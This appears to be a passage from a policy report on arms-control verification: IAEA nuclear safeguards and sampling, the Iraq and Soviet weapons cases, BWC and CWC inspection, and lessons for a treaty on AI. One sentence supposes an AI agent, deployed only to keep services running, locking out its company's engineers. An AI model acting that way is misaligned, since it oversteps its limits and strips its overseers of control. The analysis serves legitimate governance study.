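The second guess concerned submarines. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses, so a state without nuclear weapons may run a warship on a nuclear reactor. The treaty requires inspection only of material in peaceful activities, which left open how to treat a submarine's fuel. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model inspection agreement, which exists specifically for submarines, lets a state remove this fuel from inspection, according to FAS's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017).

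Mayhew (2023), in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, describes how governments negotiated the rule for withdrawing nuclear material from inspection for military uses that the NPT allows, such as naval propulsion. The head of the IAEA wanted its board to approve each case, but governments objected that no member should be able to block a use that the treaty allows. They agreed that a state must tell the agency the amount and composition of the material it withdraws, must not use the material for explosives, and must put it back under inspection when it returns to peaceful use.

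No state had made such an arrangement by 2023, half a century after the negotiations. Australia now plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its pact with Britain and the United States. A paper opposing the project, which the IAEA circulated in 2024, puts the fuel at four tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 160 bombs at 25 kilograms each. How much that matters depends partly on whether the Australian government could access the fuel, which Mayhew expects any arrangement to take into account.

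### A virus designed with AI

Suppose a government laboratory uses a biological AI model to design a version of a known virus that existing vaccines cannot stop. A company makes the DNA from the model's genetic sequence, and the laboratory grows the virus. If the government wants a weapon, it has broken the BWC, and probably did so before the virus existed, because Article I bans development as well as production. The treaty allows the same virus if the laboratory grows a small amount to test a better vaccine.

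Using AI changes neither answer. Bijl and colleagues think the definition covers AI-designed pathogens because they are still biological agents. *¿Cuál será el impacto de la IA en el tratado sobre armas*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article reprinted by the Argentine defence university UNDEF, takes the same view.

The model itself is much harder to bring under Article I. It is neither an agent nor a toxin. It might count as equipment, but the treaty bans only equipment designed to use agents for hostile purposes, such as a spray tank, and this model designs an agent without delivering it. Even if a government trained a model solely to invent weapons, the most natural reading is that the training would be part of an illegal weapons programme and the model would be evidence of the breach. An identical model at a vaccine company would remain legal.

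The same reasoning applies to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anybody can copy like a file. Article III forbids parties "in any way to assist" a state, a group of states or an international organisation in acquiring biological weapons, and one government sending weights to another for that purpose would surely count. But this clause does not mention private groups. The article's ban on transfers covers any recipient, but only transfers of the agents, weapons and equipment themselves. Security Council Resolution 1540 more clearly prohibits giving weights to terrorists, because it forbids states to support private groups that seek biological weapons.

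The BWC applies to the company that trained the model only through its government, which must take "any necessary measures" under Article IV. Alexanian and colleagues argue that Article IV already obliges governments to control synthetic DNA, and that governments should require suppliers to check both the sequences ordered and the customers ordering them.

The argument is convincing for DNA, which can become the forbidden agent in a customer's laboratory. It is weaker for a model, which supplies information that a customer may or may not be able to use. A government that knew a domestic company's model was giving people substantial help with weapons would struggle to defend inaction. But the treaty does not specify whether it must license the company, test the model or restrict the weights, so two governments could respond very differently and both claim to comply.

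### When the weapon is a workflow

James Giordano, who directs a centre on future warfare at the US National Defense University, thinks the BWC fits modern biotechnology badly. In *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025), he writes that the weapon may no longer be a "discrete object". It may instead be a workflow, with data and design software in one place, DNA synthesis in another, rounds of experiments at a hired laboratory, and production somewhere else. Each step can look like ordinary research, and the steps may take place in several countries.

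He identifies five gaps. The treaty's 1972 definition covers finished weapons but gives little help in deciding when a powerful research platform has become preparation for one. The treaty has no inspections to settle such doubts. It is an agreement between states, although private groups can now do more, and countries apply Resolution 1540 unevenly. Sequences, protocols and laboratory services cross borders as data, and the export lists for sensitive goods are voluntary and cover only some countries. Finally, Article X commits the parties to share biological knowledge for peaceful purposes, which becomes harder to reconcile with security as that knowledge becomes dangerous.

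Only Giordano's points about definitions and data concern how the treaty separates forbidden from permitted work. His other points, about uneven national laws and missing inspections, describe problems that would arise under any definition. The BWC has never had a list of agents, although he describes the necessary change as a move away from listing them. The lists belong to export controls. He proposes a "living" annex that parties would update on a timetable, which would add something like a list to the treaty, covering suspicious processes and scales of work as well as technologies. The annex would be useful as guidance if it stayed subordinate to the general ban, as the CWC's schedules do. Otherwise a government could claim that whatever the annex left out was allowed.

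*Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a competition entry published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, would go further and widen the definition to include damage to infrastructure and threats that combine biology with cyberattacks. The Bulletin's article defends the existing definition and would leave the missing detail to national law. Its example is the cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers operate over the internet. Someone could use one to produce a pathogen without entering the building, so governments may need to amend their laws to control who gets access.

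The defenders have the better case on the definition. A law requiring cloud laboratories to check their customers might reveal what a customer intends, but a wider definition would not. However, the defenders rely on laws that many countries have not written. The OPCW's experts found a similar gap in chemistry. They discuss identity checks, filters for dangerous requests and tests before release for AI tools that plan chemical synthesis. But they recommend that the organisation keep a list of vendors, raise awareness among them and promote good practice, none of which would bind the vendors.

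### Drawing the line for AI

Lists require the most foresight, because drafters must name each danger in advance and amend the list whenever they have missed one. A ban on an object requires one good forecast of where the danger lies and some judgement about what to exempt. A purpose-based ban requires the least foresight, and it outlawed AI-designed viruses without its drafters having to foresee AI.

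That advantage largely disappears with general-purpose AI, because a purpose test needs evidence of purpose. In biology the evidence is often physical, such as ten tonnes of anthrax, which is far more than anyone needs to make a vaccine. A general-purpose model provides no such evidence, since the same copy can serve a vaccine company and a weapons programme equally well. Its purpose may also change after training. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers trained some models without dangerous viral sequences, and other people later added those data for beneficial work. Anybody can download and adapt a model whose weights are public. If investigators ask what a general-purpose model is for, its owner can always name a peaceful use, usually truthfully. The test would work better on a narrow model trained only to make viruses deadlier.

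A purpose test is even weaker against racing, because each government will describe its own AI as defensive and may believe it. Loss of control may involve no hostile purpose at all, as when a company deploys an AI agent only to keep its services running and the agent locks out the company's engineers.

A ban on an object would apply regardless of intent. States could, for example, prohibit superintelligence and permit weaker systems under inspection. But AI capabilities increase by degrees, so a forbidden system would be harder to recognise than a nuclear device, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that developers have no standard capability thresholds even for biological risk. Negotiators would probably resort to something measurable, such as the computing power used in training, and so end up writing a list with quantities after all. Breakout time could also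 be very short if a permitted system were only one training run away from a forbidden one. And if inspectors could visit only civilian data centres, as the NPT's inspectors see only peaceful nuclear material, the military programmes most likely to race would be exempt.

The CWC combines a broad ban with a list for inspectors, which seems the best pattern for a treaty on AI misuse. States could outlaw the use of any AI system to develop prohibited weapons, and separately list the models and laboratory services whose providers must report to a regulator. If the list omitted a model or service, the regulator would not be warned of its hostile use, but that use would still be illegal. The broad ban would not cover loss of control, so a treaty addressing that risk would depend entirely on the list, and its negotiators would have to know in advance which systems could escape human control.

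## Counting nuclear material: how inspection works where it works best

The NPT lets a state enrich uranium and separate plutonium, so the treaty's safety depends on someone noticing when material goes missing. The IAEA looks for missing material the way an auditor checks a warehouse, by comparing the records with the stock. In 2025 its staff made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

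### From a declaration to a conclusion

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. It declares what nuclear material it has and hands over the design of each nuclear plant, and inspectors check that the finished building matches the drawings. Full accounting starts when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, not at the mine.

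The operator of each plant records every delivery, shipment and loss, and from time to time measures everything on the premises. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the difference between the books and the measured stock as material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg, it should have 510 kg left. If the operator finds only 508 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. At a power station, where the material comes in fuel assemblies that people can count, this difference should be zero. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, it almost never is, because every measurement has some error.

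Inspectors verify the operator's figures by comparing the plant's records with the state's reports, counting the items and measuring some of them independently. They can use the radiation from uranium and plutonium to identify which isotopes a container holds, and often how much of them, without opening it. Used reactor fuel gives off a faint blue glow in its storage pool, which lets an inspector with a special viewer tell it from a dummy. Inspectors also send samples to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria.

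Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. An IAEA seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, but does not keep anybody out. Simpler seals have unique markings and can be used only once, while electronic seals record every opening. Inspectors do not have to measure the material again unless a seal is broken. Since the break may have been an accident, they then measure the material to check whether any is missing.

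The agency then draws a yearly conclusion about each state. The strength of that conclusion depends on how far inspectors could look beyond what the state had declared, which hardly anyone asked about until 1991.

### How much is too much, and how soon

Inspectors cannot track every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is the amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, it is the amount containing 75 kg of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich the material further.

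These amounts include what a bomb-maker would lose during manufacture. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so 8 kg is a reasonable figure for a first bomb of that type. It is too high for a state with a design that needs less plutonium.

Inspectors also have to detect missing material in time for governments to react. The agency estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal would take seven to ten days. Pure compounds of either metal would take one to three weeks, used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months.

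The agency uses these estimates to set its timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors check each kind of material. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. The agency had long missed that deadline in Iran when it issued its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The traditional goals are three months for used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency estimates that making bomb parts from metal or pure compounds takes less than a month, so a well-prepared state could finish them before the next check, and the system gives less warning for the most dangerous material than for any other.

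### How many cans to open

Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, and the government wants to secretly take 8 kg. It has to empty at least four cans and hope that inspectors don't open any of those.

If inspectors choose n of N cans at random, each empty can escapes them with a probability of 1 − n/N. The chance that all d empty cans escape is roughly that figure multiplied by itself d times, or (1 − n/N)^d. The inspectors decide what chance of missing them all they will accept, which they call β, and solve for n. This gives the formula in the IAEA's glossary:

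n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

For a 90 per cent chance of catching the theft, β is 0.1. The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.56, so n comes to 43.8 and inspectors have to check 44 cans. For a 50 per cent chance, β is 0.5 and they have to check 16. For a 20 per cent chance, they have to check six. The agency commonly uses these three detection probabilities.

The formula is a slight simplification, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. It treats each can's chance of being missed as independent of the others', although every can an inspector opens leaves fewer unopened. In this example, the exact calculation also gives 44, 16 and 6.

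A government that wants a bomb would be risking its whole programme on an even chance of discovery. If the plutonium is still missing at the next visit, a second random sample of 16 raises the total chance of discovery to about 75 per cent.

The method works because a bomb requires material from several cans. If one can held enough, inspectors would have to open 90 of the 100 to have the same 90 per cent chance of finding it missing. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which deals with audits of digital records, illustrates the same problem. If auditors give each record a one-in-ten chance of selection, they will almost certainly pick at least one of fifty bad records, but if only one record is bad, they have just a 10 per cent chance of picking it. Random checks would therefore be much less useful against a danger that needs only one hidden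 item than against one that needs a large quantity.

A thief might instead take 200 grams from each of 40 cans. The formula then requires only six checks, but each must be precise enough to show that a can is a tenth short, and a quick radiation reading might not be. Inspectors therefore divide the sample, using quick methods on many items to find empty containers and slower, more precise methods on a few to find small losses.

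### Where the arithmetic fails

Sampling can catch an operator who falsifies the books. But at a large reprocessing plant, an operator may be able to take some plutonium without falsifying anything, by reporting truthfully that it is unaccounted for and letting everyone put it down to measurement error.

The glossary lists an expected error of 0.2 per cent of the material for plants that enrich uranium and 1 per cent for plants that reprocess plutonium. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly what Japan planned for Rokkasho, a 1 per cent error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

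The 80 kg is a standard deviation, so an honest plant would often report differences of that size in either direction. If inspectors raised the alarm only when the apparent loss exceeded two standard deviations, or 160 kg, they would accuse an honest operator about 2.3 per cent of the time. The theft of 8 kg, enough for one bomb, would raise the chance of an alarm to only 2.9 per cent, so the yearly balance is practically useless for detecting a loss of that size.

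More frequent balances help somewhat. If the operator draws up a balance every month, only about 670 kg passes through the plant between balances, and the error falls to less than 7 kg. But some errors repeat from month to month. A scale that reads slightly low in January will probably read low in February too, and a thief could take a little each month. To reduce the yearly error to 8 kg, the plant would have to measure plutonium to within 0.1 per cent, twice as accurately as the agency expects for uranium enrichment, the most precise process on its list.

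Inspectors at such plants therefore also depend on cameras, radiation detectors at the exits and close knowledge of the pipework. These measures make theft much harder, but they only allow inspectors to say that they saw nobody take plutonium out, which is weaker assurance than confirming that all of it is still there.

### Iraq's other programme

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they counted the reactor fuel and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site, and the government was building a secret enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of the capital. The scientists mainly used calutrons, which separate the two forms of uranium with powerful magnets. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima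 bomb, then largely given them up because they used so much electricity.

The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons work and gave inspectors far greater powers than they had in any other country. An Iraqi defector told American officials about the calutrons, and American reconnaissance pictures helped inspectors find the equipment as Iraqi troops moved it. In June 1991 inspectors photographed a convoy of lorries carrying calutron parts while soldiers fired warning shots. Three months later inspectors found documents on the design of a bomb.

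They also learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and make a single bomb before inspectors could stop it. The war interrupted the work. Regular inspections had given Iraq a reason to build its main programme elsewhere, but they might not have stopped a government willing to break the treaty openly and quickly.

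Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, including any it had failed to declare, so the failure did not come from a gap in the wording. But inspectors checked only whether Iraq's declarations were correct, not whether they were complete. The agency concentrated on declared material at declared sites, and its member governments had not pressed it to do more.

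Western intelligence agencies had not done much better. They had noticed some of Iraq's attempts to buy centrifuge parts but had missed the calutrons, a publicly documented technology, partly because few people expected anyone to return to such an inefficient method.

### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began reviewing how it could look for secret activities. Some of the resulting changes needed no new legal powers. The rest became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state can add to its existing agreement.

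A state with an Additional Protocol must report its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, as well as its stocks of nuclear material. Inspectors can visit places that have never held declared material, usually with a day's notice, for example to resolve a question about the state's reports.

They can also take swipe samples. An inspector wipes a very clean cotton cloth over a wall or a machine, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Enrichment leaves such dust behind, and the isotopes in it show what kind of work took place. The analysis is so sensitive that inspectors first wipe their own hands and clothes to check that they have not carried in dust from elsewhere. The protocol also lets inspectors sample air, water and soil across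 a wide area, but only once the agency's board has approved the method.

The IAEA reported to its 2025 general conference that 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force by the end of June that year. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to an EU statement to the agency's board. The protocol is voluntary, and at the end of 2024, 47 states, including Brazil and Egypt, had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no protocol, as Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports.

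The agency's yearly conclusions reflect this difference. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states, each of which had a protocol in force. For another 61 states with protocols, it could vouch only for the material they had declared, because its wider evaluation was unfinished. For a state with an ordinary agreement and no protocol, it can never conclude more than that. Even the stronger conclusion means only that inspectors looked at the whole country and found no sign of anything hidden, and the agency acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible.

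### What intelligence adds

Inspectors can't find secret plants by random sampling, because they have no list of them to sample from. Instead, the IAEA combines its own inspections with trade records, published research, information from governments and satellite images, buying more than 2,800 images in 2025. Outsiders have sometimes revealed secret work first. Wasil and colleagues describe how an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran in 2002.

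Intelligence can also point to a weapons programme that does not exist. In early 2003 the American and British governments maintained that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors went back, examined the suspected sites and reported finding no evidence of this. They also established that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded anyway and found no active nuclear weapons programme.

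In 1991 the inspectors needed a tip to know where to look. In 2003 governments had plenty of tips, and the inspectors were right to doubt them. Inspectors may miss a hidden plant altogether if they have no intelligence to guide them, but without inspectors other countries can do little to judge whether an accusation is true, especially when it comes from a government that wants a war.

### Why counting works

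Counting works partly because the material for a bomb is scarce and hard to make. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to produce it in a reactor and then separate it from highly radioactive fuel. This work and uranium enrichment both require equipment that other governments can watch for.

The material is also easy to recognise once inspectors have access to it, because each isotope has its own pattern of radiation, which a government cannot change. A kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place at a time, so a government that moves it to a secret workshop leaves a gap in the store. If the government fills that gap with a kilogram borrowed from another plant, inspectors can find the shortage by visiting both plants on the same day.

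Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that successful arms-control inspections share this reliance on physical measurement. Their example is a 1987 treaty that required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz think AI has no equivalent yet. Specialists can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods do not produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive. AI chips are closer to plutonium, since they are physical objects that take enormous factories to make.

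### What inspectors need to understand

Inspectors can count plutonium without knowing how to shape a bomb's explosives or time its detonators, so the argument from human limits is a weak objection to this part of their work.

Inspection does rely on some knowledge of bomb design to set the significant quantity. Suppose a designer works out how to build a bomb with 4 kg of plutonium and the IAEA does not know. In the store with 100 cans, the government now needs to empty only two. Inspectors who check 44 cans believe they have a 90 per cent chance of catching it, but their real chance is about 69 per cent. That is a serious loss, but inspection would still work most of the time, and the agency could restore the old odds by opening more cans.

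Searching for hidden plants takes more imagination. The agency's analysts work out every plausible series of steps by which a state could obtain one significant quantity. For example, a state might remove used fuel from a declared store, secretly separate the plutonium at a declared plant, and turn it into metal at a site nobody knows about. The analysts can direct inspectors only to paths they have thought of. The experts overlooked calutrons, which their own profession had invented, so getting past them did not take a superior mind.

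Advanced AI could therefore weaken nuclear inspection in two ways. It could help a cheat design a bomb that needs less stolen material, though inspectors would still have material to count. It would be worse if AI helped a state build a smaller or less conspicuous enrichment plant, because the state could supply the plant with uranium from an undeclared mine and never touch its declared material.

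## Biological and chemical weapons: one ban without inspectors, one with

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) does not. Diplomats often say this is because diverted biological material is hard to detect. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing plutonium, but if someone takes a drop from a flask of anthrax bacteria, the rest grow back to replace it. The difficulty is real, but governments have also turned down inspections that would probably have worked against a large weapons programme.

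### What the BWC has instead

Article V of the BWC obliges parties to consult one another about any problem. Since 1986 any party has been able to call a formal consultative meeting, and two have done so. Cuba called one in 1997, claiming that an American aircraft had spread a crop pest. Russia called the other in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine, without good evidence, of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Neither meeting reached a firm conclusion.

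Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, a party can complain to the UN Security Council, and all parties must cooperate if the Council investigates. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct. Russia made the only formal complaint so far, in 2022. Its proposal for an inquiry failed, with Russia and China in favour, three members against and ten abstaining.

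The parties also exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures. They agreed to this at a review conference, so the commitment is political and a government that sends nothing faces no penalty. The reports should cover laboratories, biodefence, vaccine plants, disease outbreaks, publication of research, national laws and past weapons programmes, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), 106 parties filed in 2023 and 113 in 2024, a record and about 60 per cent of the membership. By 1993, after seven rounds, only 58 states had ever filed, and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, counted just 12 that had filed every time.

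Nobody has the job of checking whether the reports are true. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, blame the reports' limited usefulness on low participation, doubts about accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access. The support unit that collects the reports has four staff, while the OPCW, the inspectorate for chemical weapons, has about 500.

### The Soviet programme

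The Soviet Union was one of the BWC's three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official documents. It had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and expanded the work after signing the treaty in 1972. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which outwardly developed medicines and vaccines while many of its scientists turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height in the late 1980s. By his account, one plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year if war came.

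On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB took away the hospital records. In 1980 the American government asked for an explanation under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention and got the same answer. It had little reason to go to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

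People do catch anthrax from meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned against biological weapons since the 1960s. The truth came out gradually over more than a decade. Two pathologists in the city, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples, which later showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and was by then president of Russia, acknowledged that the military had caused it.

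Meselson then took a team to the city. They worked out where the victims had been on 2 April and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Livestock had died along the same line, up to 50 km away. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, and perhaps only a few milligrams.

Pasechnik's defection also led American and British experts to tour four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Without him, they would not have known where to go. The short tour was enough to make them suspicious, because they saw chambers for testing aerosols and explosions, which a vaccine institute would have little need for. Their hosts denied any weapons work. A 1992 agreement provided for further visits, but the visitors never got into Russia's military laboratories.

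### Twenty-one measures and a failed protocol

In September 1991 the BWC's parties asked an Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, soon known as VEREX, to study verification "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group met four times in 1992 and 1993, and its *Report* (1993) identifies 21 possible measures. Some can be done from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, studying satellite images and collecting data on equipment sales. Others require access to a site, such as interviewing staff, taking samples, auditing records and giving workers medical examinations.

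The experts assessed each measure against six criteria:

- how much information it provides, and how good that information is
- whether it can tell forbidden work from permitted work
- whether it can settle doubts about compliance
- what technology, staff and equipment it needs
- its financial, legal, safety and organisational consequences
- its effect on research, industry and trade secrets.

The second criterion is the hardest for a biological inspectorate to meet, because the treaty bans a purpose but inspectors can see only equipment and germs. A summary by FAS (1993) records that the experts thought the measures could be useful "to varying degrees" in building confidence, but did not think governments could rely on any one of them alone. At a BWC Special Conference in 1994, governments took up the idea of combining visits with remote monitoring and insisted on protecting companies' secrets.

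Negotiations on a legally binding protocol ran from 1995 to 2001. In March 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a 210-page compromise. It would have created an inspectorate whose main tasks were to visit declared sites regularly and investigate suspicious ones. The final round opened in July. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that in the first two days of that round, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states involved backed the text as the basis for a final deal.

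On 25 July the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator argued in a speech, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001), that the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance and that inspections would put national security and business secrets at risk. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) reports a third concern, about the groups of countries that coordinate export controls on sensitive goods. The United States would not accept the text "even with changes", as the Acronym Institute reported. It also rejected the whole idea of a binding protocol, and the talks collapsed.

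Not every American expert agreed. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC, told Congress two weeks earlier that the draft had clear flaws but that completing it would make the country safer. Others think the talks would have failed anyway, because several governments wanted the protocol to weaken export controls, which the United States and its allies would never have accepted.

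### Would inspectors have found anything?

Critics of biological inspection point out that a weapons laboratory can be small, that everything in it may have an innocent use, and that staff can sterilise a fermentation tank within hours. The Pentagon tested part of this argument around 2000 in Project Bacchus. A small team used ordinary commercial equipment to build a plant in the Nevada desert that could have made anthrax, though it made a harmless substitute instead. Critics argue that a clean inspection report would be worse than no report, because it would reassure governments without good reason.

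Supporters reply that a cheat has to evade all the measures at once. Even if a laboratory can explain its tanks, its staff must give consistent answers in interviews, its purchases must match its declared research, and its workers must not have been vaccinated against a disease they supposedly never handle. Keeping the cover story consistent costs money and limits how many people can work on the programme.

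Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose inspectors use four independent measures, each with a 30 per cent chance of exposing a weapons laboratory. The chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76 per cent. But suppose each measure also raises suspicion at 5 per cent of honest laboratories. Then the chance that an honest laboratory comes under suspicion is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 18.5 per cent. In a country with 1,000 honest laboratories, inspectors would have about 185 false leads.

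They could wait until two measures raise suspicion at the same place. That would cut the false leads to about 14, but it would also lower the chance of catching the cheat to 35 per cent. The real chance may be lower, since one good cover story can defeat several measures at once. Still, a government might hesitate to start a programme with a one-in-three risk of exposure at each round of inspections. The supporters' case is strong for a programme like the Soviet one, with thousands of staff and plants built to make tonnes of anthrax, but weak for a few people in a rented room, because they would never declare the room and no inspector would visit it.

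### How chemical inspection works

A state that joins the CWC declares any chemical weapons it has, any factories that made them and the civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals. OPCW inspectors stayed at each weapons destruction plant while it was running and watched the work. Russia destroyed the last of its declared stock in 2017. The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished in July 2023, eleven years after the latest date the treaty allowed.

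Inspectors also visit civilian industry, and made about 240 of these inspections a year before the Covid-19 pandemic. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1, the list of chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, such as sarin. A country may have no more than one tonne of these in total. A plant that makes bulk industrial chemicals gets five days' notice, and the visit normally lasts no more than a day. Inspectors compare the plant's records with its declaration, check whether its pipes and reactors could make something else, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. If they take a sample, they can set their instrument to report only substances on an agreed list, so they don't learn the company's recipes.

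Routine inspections cover only declared sites. To look for hidden ones, any CWC member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused government can't refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused government can shield some rooms and papers from view, but must then make every reasonable effort to show in another way that these have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

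No member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 28 years. A member that requests one looks foolish or malicious if the inspectors find nothing, and may be challenged in return. The accused also has time to clean up, since inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours between arriving in the country and entering the site. When members suspected that Syria had hidden part of its chemical weapons stockpile, they relied on other OPCW procedures. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, though that is hard to establish, and the threat presumably weakens the longer members go without requesting one.

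### Why chemistry was easier

To use sarin on a battlefield, an army needs tonnes of it and tonnes of precursor chemicals. Those quantities require factories, deliveries and storage tanks, and the chemicals, unlike pathogens, do not multiply by themselves. Inspectors can therefore compare what goes into a plant with what comes out, much as nuclear inspectors do, though less precisely.

CBW Events notes that the same comparison hardly works in biology, because living organisms reproduce and die. If bacteria double every hour and have enough food and space, one gram becomes about a kilogram in ten hours and about a tonne in twenty. A government could hide a single vial, destroy the rest of its stock in front of inspectors and start again the next day. Model weights pose a similar problem, because copying them leaves the original in place.

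Reproduction also makes trade secrets harder to protect. A sample from a chemical plant can reveal a recipe, but a few living cells from a drug company's tank may be the product itself, which a competitor could grow. Partly for this reason, American drug companies opposed regular visits under the BWC protocol. The American chemical industry, by contrast, had helped design the CWC's inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty.

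Politics mattered at least as much as chemistry in giving the CWC inspectors and the BWC none. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted compulsory inspections on Soviet territory, and three years later Washington and Moscow agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. By the time negotiators finished the CWC in 1992, the two countries with the largest stockpiles had already decided to give them up, and each wanted proof that the other would do the same. The BWC's negotiators had no such incentive in 1971. President Nixon had already ended the American programme unilaterally, and his advisers thought biological weapons were of so little use in war that a ban did not need inspections.

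### Ignorance or unwillingness?

Iraq is the best evidence that inspectors can find a biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had the power to go almost anywhere in the country. Iraq denied having made biological weapons. By early 1995 the inspectors had learnt from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could use, and Iraqi officials could not account for some 17 tonnes of it. The inspectors could not measure how much bacteria Iraq had grown, so they relied on the medium as evidence of production. In July Iraqi officials admitted to making anthrax and botulinum toxin, and after a senior official defected in August they admitted to putting them into bombs and missiles.

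Iraq had just lost a war, and no government would volunteer for inspections like those. But the case undermines the claim that nobody knows how to detect a large biological programme. The governments that agreed to the ban without inspectors in 1972, and the one that refused them in 2001, could have had a system that made a programme of Soviet size much riskier to run. Large state programmes therefore go uninspected mostly because governments have been unwilling to accept inspectors.

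The American government expected the protocol to expose its biodefence work and its companies' secrets in return for a modest chance of catching a violator. A far-sighted government might have refused it for the same reasons, though it would have had less reason to refuse even an amended text. Stronger political will would not have solved the problem of small laboratories either, because no method known in 1993 could find one without a tip, and none can now.

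The two explanations also reinforce each other. According to CBW Events, nobody has thoroughly examined the science of BWC verification since VEREX finished its report. Biologists have since learnt to read a whole genome in hours, which might help an inspector to tell whether a laboratory has altered a germ or to trace a sample to its source. Governments stopped studying verification, which partly explains why they may still not know how well such methods would work in an inspection.

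### The talks of 2022 to 2026

The parties reopened the question in late 2022, when their ninth review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group covers seven areas: cooperation on peaceful biology, scientific developments, transparency, compliance and verification, national laws, help for a country under attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances. It may propose legally binding measures, but only by consensus, so any government can block them.

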